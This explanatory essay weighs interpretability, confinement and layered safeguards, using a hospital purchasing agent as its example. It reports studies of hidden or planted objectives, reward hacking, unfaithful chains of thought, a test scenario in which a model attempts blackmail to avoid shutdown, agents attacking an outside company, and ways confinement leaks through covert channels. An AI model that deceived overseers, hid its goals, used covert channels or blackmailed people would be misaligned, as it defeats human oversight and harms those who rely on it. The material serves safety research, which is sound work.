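Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such results. When data is limited, there are usually many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions. If these models are numerous and varied enough, at least one of them is probably simple. She presents this as a theory that still needs support, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model.

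In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues instead that careful tests of accuracy can matter more in medicine than an explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. His objection is serious where such tests are possible, but a system that is accurate in a test may not be accurate at another hospital. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs.

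The kind of data matters more for the purchasing agent. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of offences, whereas the agent also reads emails and ward notes. Amodei describes a feature of language models, called superposition, that may mean a readable agent has to give up some ability. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, which lets it learn more but leaves most single neurons with no clear meaning. Rudin's closest reply is a network her group built that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on, but identifying birds is a much narrower task than reading a hospital's correspondence. Some writers go further, claiming that the most valuable abilities are the ones nobody can explain, which is an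 argument for confinement.

The hospital could avoid part of this dispute by dividing the work. A language model could read a supplier's email and record "delivery late: yes", and the scorecard could then determine whether to reorder. The pharmacist could check the recorded fact against the email and the decision against the scorecard. This would suit routine orders, but not an open-ended job such as negotiating a new supply contract.

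### Attribution after the fact

When a model is too complicated to read, separate software can estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. A popular method called SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In its ideal form, it introduces the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the model's output.

Suppose two purchasing agents both order 40 boxes of blood thinner when stock is low and the operating schedule is busy. In other conditions they order different amounts.

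| Conditions | Agent A orders | Agent B orders |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Low stock only | 25 | 30 |
| Busy schedule only | 15 | 20 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

For agent A, low stock adds 15 boxes if it comes first (25 − 10) and 25 if it comes second (40 − 15), so its average contribution is 20. The busy schedule adds 5 or 15, an average of 10. For agent B, low stock always adds 20 and the busy schedule always adds 10. The pharmacist therefore receives the same explanation for both agents, which attributes 20 of the extra boxes to low stock and 10 to the schedule. If the schedule turns out to be wrong, agent A will reduce its order to 25 and agent B to 30. The attribution is correct by its own rule, but she can't tell from it which agent she has.

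Rudin also objects more generally to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the second model always agreed with the first, the hospital could discard the first and use the second. If it agrees 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user doesn't know which. The second model can also reach the same predictions from different inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because a simple model fitted to COMPAS scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to use age in a more complicated way than the simple model could represent, so race may have been a proxy for what that model missed. COMPAS may not use race as an input. If so, ProPublica's model was a poor guide to how COMPAS works, though COMPAS could still treat racial groups unfairly.

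Some attributions are also too vague to be useful. Rudin reproduces heat maps that mark where an image classifier found evidence in a photograph of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Sengupta and colleagues also warn that people can manipulate SHAP to hide a model's use of sensitive information.

Even so, attribution takes little effort and can expose a bad reason. Rudin concedes that an after-the-fact explanation could have caught the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable". If a report attributed most of an order to the supplier's rebate, the pharmacist would be right to investigate. She should put much less weight on a report that mentioned only stock and schedules.

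### Examining internal activity

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) surveys the main techniques, which vary in the strength of the evidence they provide. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from the model's internal activity, such as whether the model's statement is false. Probes need little computation, but they can detect information that the model never uses. Activation patching gives better evidence of cause. Researchers replace part of the activity in one run with activity from another and see whether the output changes. Doing this throughout a large model takes a great deal of computation.

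Sparse autoencoders separate a model's overlapping activity into distinct features that people can often name. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced a technique that gives its results in words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change in that state would affect the final state, from which the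 model chooses its words, at the current point in the text and at later points. They then averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at the chosen layer)

The symbol ∂ marks a small change, and J is a table of numbers, with a separate table for each layer. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's usual step for turning a final state into words. This gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. They named the technique the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for such a table. Averaging over many texts helps to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from the peculiarities of one passage.

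A word on the list might accompany the model's reasoning without affecting it, so the researchers also tested whether changing the word's pattern changed the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high on the list partway through the model's processing. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the pattern was helping to produce the answer.

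The lens can also help in studying models that recognise a test. In one simulated scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared among the lens's words early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns for such words and ran the scenario again. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. A test of behaviour alone would have found no blackmail and missed that the model sometimes attempts it when these patterns are suppressed.

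The readings need careful interpretation, since in the same scenario the list included "murder" although the model did nothing of the kind. The lens also reads less than a tenth of the activity inside a model, and it works best for concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while a model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the wrong language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised bad habit might also bypass the part they can read. If the hospital's agent has chosen the brand with the larger rebate thousands of times in training, the word "rebate" might never appear in the readings.

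### Searching for a planted goal

The best way to test an explanation method is to use it on a case where someone already knows the answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues created such a case. They taught a model that the reward models used in its training gave higher scores to responses with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. The model learned to aim for those higher scores and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this goal then investigated the model. The three teams that could study its internal activity and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its replies, did not.

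This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but the comparison involves only four teams and doesn't isolate how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which an auditor of a commercial model may never see. Amodei makes the suitably modest claim that, in an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, several teams succeeded and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

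Gurnee and colleagues examined the same model in 2026 with the Jacobian lens. They gave it three kinds of prompt: neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touched on one of the odd preferences, and questions about the model itself. At the start of the response, "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal. An older, simpler lens found neither word even in the model that had the goal. But the researchers already knew which words to look for, while the four teams had the much harder task of working out what the goal was.

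A second experiment shows why a suspicious word does not prove a bad goal. Other researchers had taught a model to cheat on programming tasks by first training it on documents that described ways of cheating, then having it practise on the tasks. Gurnee and colleagues examined the model at successive stages of training, using 40 ordinary programming requests. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent after the full training, while a comparison model showed essentially none. But the words were already prominent when the model had been trained only on the documents. An auditor who saw them at that stage would have had a useful warning, but could not have inferred that the model had learned to cheat in practice.

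### What the chain of thought leaves out

The agent's chain of thought is the easiest explanation to obtain, because the pharmacist can read it without special tools. To measure whether it is faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic supplied that influence by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

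A hospital could run a similar test. Suppose engineers add a note praising one brand to 200 trial orders, and the agent switches to that brand in 80 of them. If its reasoning mentions the note in 20 of the 80, the measured faithfulness is 25%. In the other 60 cases, the pharmacist reads about price and delivery times but not about the note that changed the decision.

Both models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages may not describe current ones. The task also makes unfaithful reasoning especially easy, since a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Longer calculations are harder to do silently. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives arithmetic of two or three steps as an example of what the best models can manage in a single pass (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable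 Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A month's forecast for 300 drugs takes far more steps, so the agent will probably have to write many of them out. The pharmacist can therefore rely on the text more to learn how the agent calculated a quantity than to learn why it preferred a supplier.

The Jacobian lens is a newer way to compare a model's text with its internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its reply, selecting the outcome it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens immediately afterwards, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. The situation is artificial, and the figure doesn't measure the same thing as Chen's, but the result shows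 that a model can argue fluently for a choice while its internal activity contains signs of conflict with that choice.

Asking the agent follow-up questions may help, if it cooperates. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes long conversations in which a model works out what a person has misunderstood and adapts its explanation. A pharmacist could learn a lot this way about how the agent forecasts demand. But Kim and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's internals when the concern is deception, because a deceptive model may mislead the person it is teaching. A persuasive agent could also weaken the pharmacist's control over it, which matters for confinement.

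### Legal duties to explain

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these demands law for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware that they may trust it too readily.

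Under Article 86, an organisation that relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision about someone must explain to that person the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

High-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay applies to Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so its timing may differ. A hospital's purchasing agent probably falls outside all three articles, because the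 listed uses include software that prioritises emergency patients but not buying drugs.

The Act does not settle how faithful an explanation must be. Article 86 requires one that is "clear and meaningful", and a plausible but false explanation could seem to be both. Rudin raised the same problem with the EU's earlier data protection law, which left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete. She proposed banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. Unlike a duty to explain, either rule would make companies try to build a readable model.

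### Whether inspection can rule out deception

Nanda's 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* gives the best-known argument against relying on interpretability. Present techniques make errors and leave much of a model unexplained. To show that a model is not deceptive, researchers would have to rule out deception everywhere in it, including the parts they cannot read. Nanda doubts they will manage this before very powerful systems arrive. He is no more confident in behavioural tests, and he recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

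Nanda's response a year later to the Jacobian lens fits this view. He reproduced the central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose internals are open to anyone, and found the evidence persuasive. He would like to use the lens when auditing Google's own models, but he expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, so he values it mainly as a source of hypotheses for auditors to test. He adds that practically no existing interpretability technique could flag everything important.

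Even an imperfect scan can greatly reduce risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 models in every 1,000 are deceptive, and that a scan flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. It will flag 9 deceptive models and about 50 honest ones, so a flagged model has roughly a 15% chance of being deceptive. Of the about 941 models that pass, one is deceptive, so a clean scan lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 1% to about 0.1%. This supports Amodei's reply that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes problems easier to find.

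The weak point in this calculation is the 90%. Researchers can measure it only on models they know to be deceptive, and in practice those are mostly models in which somebody planted the deception. A goal that arose during ordinary training might leave different traces, so a scan that found nine out of ten planted goals could find far fewer of these, and the hospital couldn't tell that from a clean result.

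Kim, Nanda and colleagues suggest questioning a model while changing its internal activity. This would make deception harder to sustain, because a deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence it did not control. They offer this as a direction for research, and it would still leave some doubt. A clean scan and a sensible chain of thought would give the pharmacist good reason to trust the agent with more than she would on its test results alone, but neither would limit the loss if the scan had missed something.

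## The case for relying on confinement

The pharmacist can check that the hospital's $20,000 daily cap works by submitting a test order for $20,001. Evidence about the agent's goals and reasoning is much harder to collect, and she has to collect it again whenever the developer replaces the model behind the agent. The cap still applies to the new model.

People who put confinement first argue from cases like this that a limit on actions works whatever the system's goals are and whether or not anyone understands it. A hospital can therefore impose one now, before researchers have learned to instil the right goals or to read a model's internals. It can also calculate the most money it could lose. If the agent can spend up to $20,000 a day and an accountant reviews its orders every Friday, it can misspend at most 7 × $20,000 = $140,000 between reviews.

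Carlsmith distinguishes between controlling an AI's motives and controlling its options, a division close to Bostrom's. Confinement controls options by hardening the environment the system works in. If an AI never has an option with a real chance of leading to a takeover, its motives don't affect whether it takes over, though they still affect how well it does its job. Developers who rely on motives need the AI to turn down such an option every time it has one. Carlsmith thinks that writers on alignment have paid too little attention to options, especially for systems near human ability.

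In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that developers can get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, each with a bounded task, a limited budget and limited time, without building one general agent that pursues a long-term goal. A hospital could use one service to forecast demand, another to compare prices and another to draft orders. The forecasting service could still make a bad forecast, but it could not spend money.

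### An argument from unexplainable abilities

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, bases the case for confinement on a claim about explanation. The argument is a six-step proof by contradiction that relies on the idea of an expert system, a program like MYCIN that applies if-then rules.

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
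2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Forty years of experience show that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So no such set of rules can cover everything a language model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are those that rules cannot capture, because developers could already get the rest from expert systems.

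The weak point is step 4. The expert systems people wrote by hand, usually after interviewing specialists, were weaker than language models. The proof requires this to be true of every possible set of rules, including sets that software might one day extract from a trained model, and the history of expert systems doesn't show that.

Cheng argues that the obstacle to explainability is one of structure, not quantity, because discrete rules cannot capture variables that depend on one another continuously. A skilled butcher's best wrist angle, for example, depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force already applied, which depends on the earlier angle. But a language model runs on a digital computer, which only applies discrete rules to numbers of limited precision. An engineer could in principle print out all those operations, and the list would reproduce the model's behaviour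 exactly. The list would be far too long for anyone to read, but that is an obstacle of quantity, which better tools might reduce.

The steps also don't fully support the conclusion. At most, they show that some abilities can't be written as human-readable rules, not that this is true of every valuable ability. Rudin's readable models predicted credit risk as well as black boxes did, and lenders value that ability.

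Cheng also considers three ways around the problem. The first is for a model to explain itself, which Cheng rules out with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But that theorem is about what a formal system can prove, and it doesn't prevent a program from describing itself. Programmers have long written programs that print their own complete text. The second is for a larger model to explain a smaller one. Cheng objects that someone would then have to explain the larger model, but a pharmacist can rely on a well-tested measuring instrument without fully understanding it. The third is for people and models to collaborate. Cheng rejects this because neither can fully explain itself, but that leaves open whether one could explain the other.

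The practical recommendation survives these objections because it assumes much less than the proof does. Cheng compares alignment to education, which reduces crime but doesn't end it, and observes that societies rely more on physical barriers as the possible harm grows. They punish theft after it happens, require a license before someone drives, lock up military weapons, and require several people to act together to use a nuclear one. Nobody can explain a model well today, and that is enough for the comparison to apply. Cheng's position is also milder than the title suggests. Cheng opposes relying *solely* on alignment, and values partial interpretability for finding dangerous blind spots. The nuclear example supports this milder position, because governments vet the people who guard warheads as well as putting fences around them.

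### Leaks, oracles and levels of isolation

Anyone who relies on confinement has to decide what the limits should cover. Lampson's 1973 note on confinement is still a good guide, although its subject was a borrowed program that might pass a customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks by the type of channel that carries them. Storage channels are places where the program can leave data for its owner to collect, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program has to produce anyway, such as the bill for its services. Covert channels are features of the system that nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

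The hospital's spending cap blocks none of these. The agent's orders are a legitimate channel, because the supplier can learn something about a patient from an order for a drug that treats only one rare disease. Even an ordinary quantity can carry information. If the agent can choose among eight quantities, its choice can convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits, enough to distinguish eight messages. If the payment software rounds every order to one of two carton sizes, the choice conveys at most 1 bit.

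Rounding is an example of what Lampson called masking, in which the customer decides what a confined program may put into its legitimate and covert channels. He also required that the program keep no memory from one use to the next, and that it call other programs only if the customer trusts them or confines them too. These rules are simple to state, but enforcing them requires first identifying every covert channel.

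In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom limit the system's job as well as its surroundings. Their oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A purchasing oracle would recommend forty boxes of blood thinner, and the pharmacist would decide whether to order them. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People act on its answers, so some designers would restrict those too.

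In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy set out levels of confinement that differ in how much communication they allow between the system and people outside. At a strict level, the system can answer only yes or no. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) summarises later work by Babcock, Yampolskiy and a colleague, who distinguished light containment, which holds only a limited AI, from heavy containment, which is meant to hold a superintelligence, and who expected sensible researchers with limited money to settle for something in between.

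Turchin adds a limit on how often people use a very capable system. Suppose each question to an oracle carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error. The chance of getting through 1,000 questions without one is

(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90

The purchasing agent, which places 500 orders a day, would reach 1,000 decisions in two days. After twenty days, the chance of no such error would fall to about 37%. Turchin therefore suggests saving the most capable systems for a few hard problems, such as writing a simpler program that then does the routine work. The calculation assumes that every question carries the same risk, which would be wrong for a system that behaved well until it received a question it could exploit.

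### How OpenAI isolates its models

OpenAI rebuilt much of its confinement in 2026 after agents in one of its tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI described changes to three parts of its research systems. The first is the workload, a single job that runs on its computers. Workloads that execute model-written code must now run in a stronger sandbox, as must software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output.

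OpenAI also isolated riskier workloads from the internet. It designed the network controls so that a breach of one workload or supporting service would not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed some services shared by many workloads and reduced standing privileges, the permissions a program holds even when it doesn't need them. The hospital could reduce its agent's standing privileges by letting it place orders only during the hour when the pharmacist is on duty to review them.

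In October OpenAI went further and began training its most advanced models without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models use a stored collection of web material instead, and agents can communicate only with authorisation. Training resumed on 1 October after a pause in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the resulting setup as a set of nested enclosures. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) separates the work from the real machine, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet.

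These arrangements give some support to the view that confinement should come first. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Developers can't rely on good goals they have not yet tried to instil. According to the November post, OpenAI depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, while alignment becomes more important as the model gains broader access. The company also says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

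### A proof that no universal checker exists

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can predict, for every AI system, whether running it would harm people. This rules out an ideal gatekeeper, which would examine any system and block it only if running it would cause harm.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, C. C takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers "stops", C runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", C stops. When C is given its own text, it therefore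 does the opposite of whatever H answers, so H is wrong about C.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible. Let Harm(R, D) be a program that always correctly determines whether program R, given input D, will harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm, which does two things in order:

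1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. Carry out an action that harms people.

T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm does harm only if it reaches the second line. It reaches that line only if T stops. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T stops on I.

Anyone with a working Harm program could use it in this way to find out whether any given program stops. No program can do that for all cases, so a working Harm program can't exist.

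A hospital's purchasing program could be written to test the even numbers above 2 one by one and order $1 million of drugs as soon as it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To predict whether it will ever place the order, a checker would have to determine whether such a number exists. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742, in modern terms, that none does, and mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove it for centuries.

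To get from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues have to assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, because it is arbitrarily complex and takes the state of the world as its input. A method that contained such a machine perfectly would then have to work for every program.

### What the proof leaves open

The payment software would stop the Goldbach program's order without having to predict what the program will do. When an order arrives, the software compares the total with $20,000, a calculation that always finishes. The proof rules out a universal predictor of harm, but an ordinary permission set does not need one, because it restricts a class of actions without examining the program that produces them.

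The proof also defines "containable" very strictly. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*, so a checker that sometimes blocks a harmless program fails their test. In practice, a hospital can accept false alarms. A checker that refused every program would be safe but useless, so the hospital could instead use one that approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety within, say, ten minutes. This checker would refuse the Goldbach program and many harmless programs that are too complicated to verify in that time, but Turing's result does not rule it out.

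CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies catastrophic risks, argues that engineers can prove things about a specific program, especially if they wrote it with proof in mind. It compares this to mathematics, where Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) likewise notes that the impossibility result holds only for arbitrary programs, though he is pessimistic about confinement for other reasons.

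Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as programs that schedule trains, but deny that this would help with a superintelligence meant to tackle epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that developers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. CSER is right about the logic, since the proof does not rule out such a design. But current agents often write and run new code as part of their work, so developers would have to give up a feature they now use heavily.

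Developers may not have to verify an AI system if they verify the enclosure that confines it, which can be much smaller and simpler. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code did what its specification required. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so a flaw in the processor could still undermine it. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the internals of a large language model.

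Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle called the busy beaver to show how fast such questions become difficult. The puzzle is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. When they published, nobody had solved it for programs with just five internal states, and researchers had yet to prove that about forty of those programs run forever. An online collaboration solved the five-state case in 2024, which fits CSER's claim that people can often answer a specific question even when no general method exists. But five states is tiny, and the six-state case is far harder, so a checker would have little hope of analysing a whole AI model.

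No version of the proof or reply to it makes harm easy to recognise. The proof assumes that a harmful action is available as a single labelled instruction. The hospital's payment software can check whether an order costs more than $20,000, but not whether buying one drug instead of another will leave a patient without treatment. So a limit can be enforced perfectly and still be the wrong one. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in the best case people would have to accept a small rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful. Most safety engineers already work on that basis.

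### Whether confinement weakens as systems improve

The more serious objection is practical, because keepers have to close every gap in an enclosure to stop the system inside from escaping through one they missed. Suppose an enclosure has 20 weaknesses and the keepers have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one remains. The more capable the system, the more likely it is to notice a remaining weakness.

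The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this objection in 1993. He imagined a prisoner whose keepers think a million times more slowly than he does. The prisoner would have nearly two years to think for every minute that passed for them, and would surely talk his way out. *On Controllability of AI* reports that researchers generally seem to agree that nobody can sustain confinement successfully. They formed that opinion, however, before anyone had tried to confine systems as capable as those of 2026.

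More time to think doesn't help against every barrier. A system that spent two years thinking about the hospital's cap would still face a single sum that it couldn't change from outside. Vinge's prisoner escapes because he can talk to people who can open the door. The objection is strongest against enclosures with many parts, especially where the system exchanges messages with people or runs its own code. Useful systems tend to need such enclosures.

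Adding layers of protection helps, but less than it would if the layers failed independently. If a system has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of three independent layers, its chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But a system skilled enough to pass one layer is probably better than average at passing the next. If each success raises its chance at the next layer to 1 in 2, the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40.

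Supporters of confinement reply that keepers know the design of the enclosure, can attack it as often as they like, and can repair any flaws they find before putting a new model inside. OpenAI now continuously uses its strongest models, with large amounts of computing power, to attack its own boundaries. These tests found gaps in its defences, and the company says it has already fixed some of them. Critics can cite the gaps as evidence that expert designers miss things, and supporters can answer that the company found them because it looked. Both points are fair, but the tests reveal only the gaps that today's models can find, so a better model needs a new test, ideally by testers at least as capable as the model.

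If those testers are also AI systems, confinement partly depends on alignment. Engineers can easily confirm a gap that a testing model reports, but they can't confirm that it has reported every gap it found. Carlsmith raises this problem for superintelligence. He thinks people would need help from advanced AI to find the weaknesses in an enclosure, and that the helpers might deliberately overlook some. He is quite pessimistic about people containing a full superintelligence with help only from much weaker systems.

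Turchin reaches a similar view after collecting more than fifty confinement measures and arranging them in four levels, like the defences of a nuclear power station. He expects the measures to have a relatively high chance of holding a human-level AI but not a superintelligence, so their main purpose would be to prevent a confined system from improving itself that far. This is an informed guess, because nobody has measured how capable a system must be before confinement fails. The hospital's agent is far below that level in one important respect, since it acts on the world mainly through orders, and simple software outside its control can count them all.

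## The case for combining all three

Suppose a forged email persuades the hospital's purchasing agent that a ward needs $15,000 of a rare drug. The payment software accepts the order because it is under the $20,000 daily cap and goes to an approved supplier. But the pharmacist reads about the email in the agent's reasoning and cancels the order, because she knows that no patient on the ward takes the drug. If instead the agent favours a supplier that pays rebates but leaves this out of its reasoning, the pharmacist sees nothing wrong, but the cap still limits the daily loss. And if the software that enforces the cap crashes, an agent with good goals will still buy sensible quantities.

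People who favour combining the three aims argue that each can fail in a different way. Training can instil a goal that nobody intended, an explanation can leave out the real reason for a decision, and a harmful action can fall within every limit set on the system. One safeguard may therefore catch a failure that another misses. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and its appeal is that no single safeguard has to be perfect.

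According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, a developer arguing that a model poses little risk from bad goals would ideally show that it lacks the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Alignment removes the motive, confinement removes the opportunity, and explainability helps the developer find out whether there is a motive.

A simple product shows why several moderate improvements can be worth as much as one great one:

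yearly loss = (times a year the agent goes wrong) × (loss per hour) × (hours until someone stops it)

Alignment mainly makes the agent go wrong less often, confinement lowers the loss per hour, and explanation helps someone notice sooner. If the agent goes wrong four times a year and wastes $2,500 an hour for eight hours each time, the hospital loses 4 × $2,500 × 8 = $80,000 a year. Halving all three numbers cuts the loss to $10,000. To get the same result from alignment alone, the hospital would need an agent that goes wrong once every two years.

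### Why an aligned system still needs a stop button

An example in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* suggests that outside control would still be needed even if developers got an AI's goals right. A passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout. The passenger's instructions matter less as the car relies more on its own judgement of what is good for the passenger.

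On this view, controllability complements alignment. Suppose the agent orders six months' supply of a scarce cancer drug for the hospital's patients, and the hospital's board then decides to share the drug with neighbouring hospitals. The agent acted correctly on the goals it had, but the board now needs a way to cancel the order and revise those goals. An aligned agent might accept this willingly, as Russell hopes, but the payment software can block the order whether or not the agent does.

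OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, warn that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### How the mix changes from training to release

OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training and shifts towards alignment later, which also fits what people need a model to do. Nobody needs a model in training to do real work, so developers can confine it tightly. An employee who uses the finished model wants it to read files and run programs, so developers have to loosen the confinement. OpenAI's November 2026 post divides the process into three stages, and IT之家's Chinese news report on the post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, adds detail about the middle one.

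| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet | Sandboxing, security and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, company code and internal infrastructure, when employees allow it | Alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers' own computers, in the case of the coding agent Codex | Increasingly, alignment and system-level controls |

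A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards, and asks whether the combination is enough given the model's abilities and access. The hospital could similarly run the agent for a month on a copy of the stock records with no connection to any supplier, then let it draft orders for the pharmacist to place, and only then let it buy within a cap.

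Monitoring matters at every stage, and it depends on monitorability. OpenAI defines this as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes this in its chain of thought. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and again before deployment.

The scheme assumes that developers will find most problems before they widen access, but they may not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Many controls judged one action at a time, while the problem came from the combined effect of the actions. Similarly, a pharmacist who reviews forty small orders separately might approve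 every one without noticing that together they use up the month's budget.

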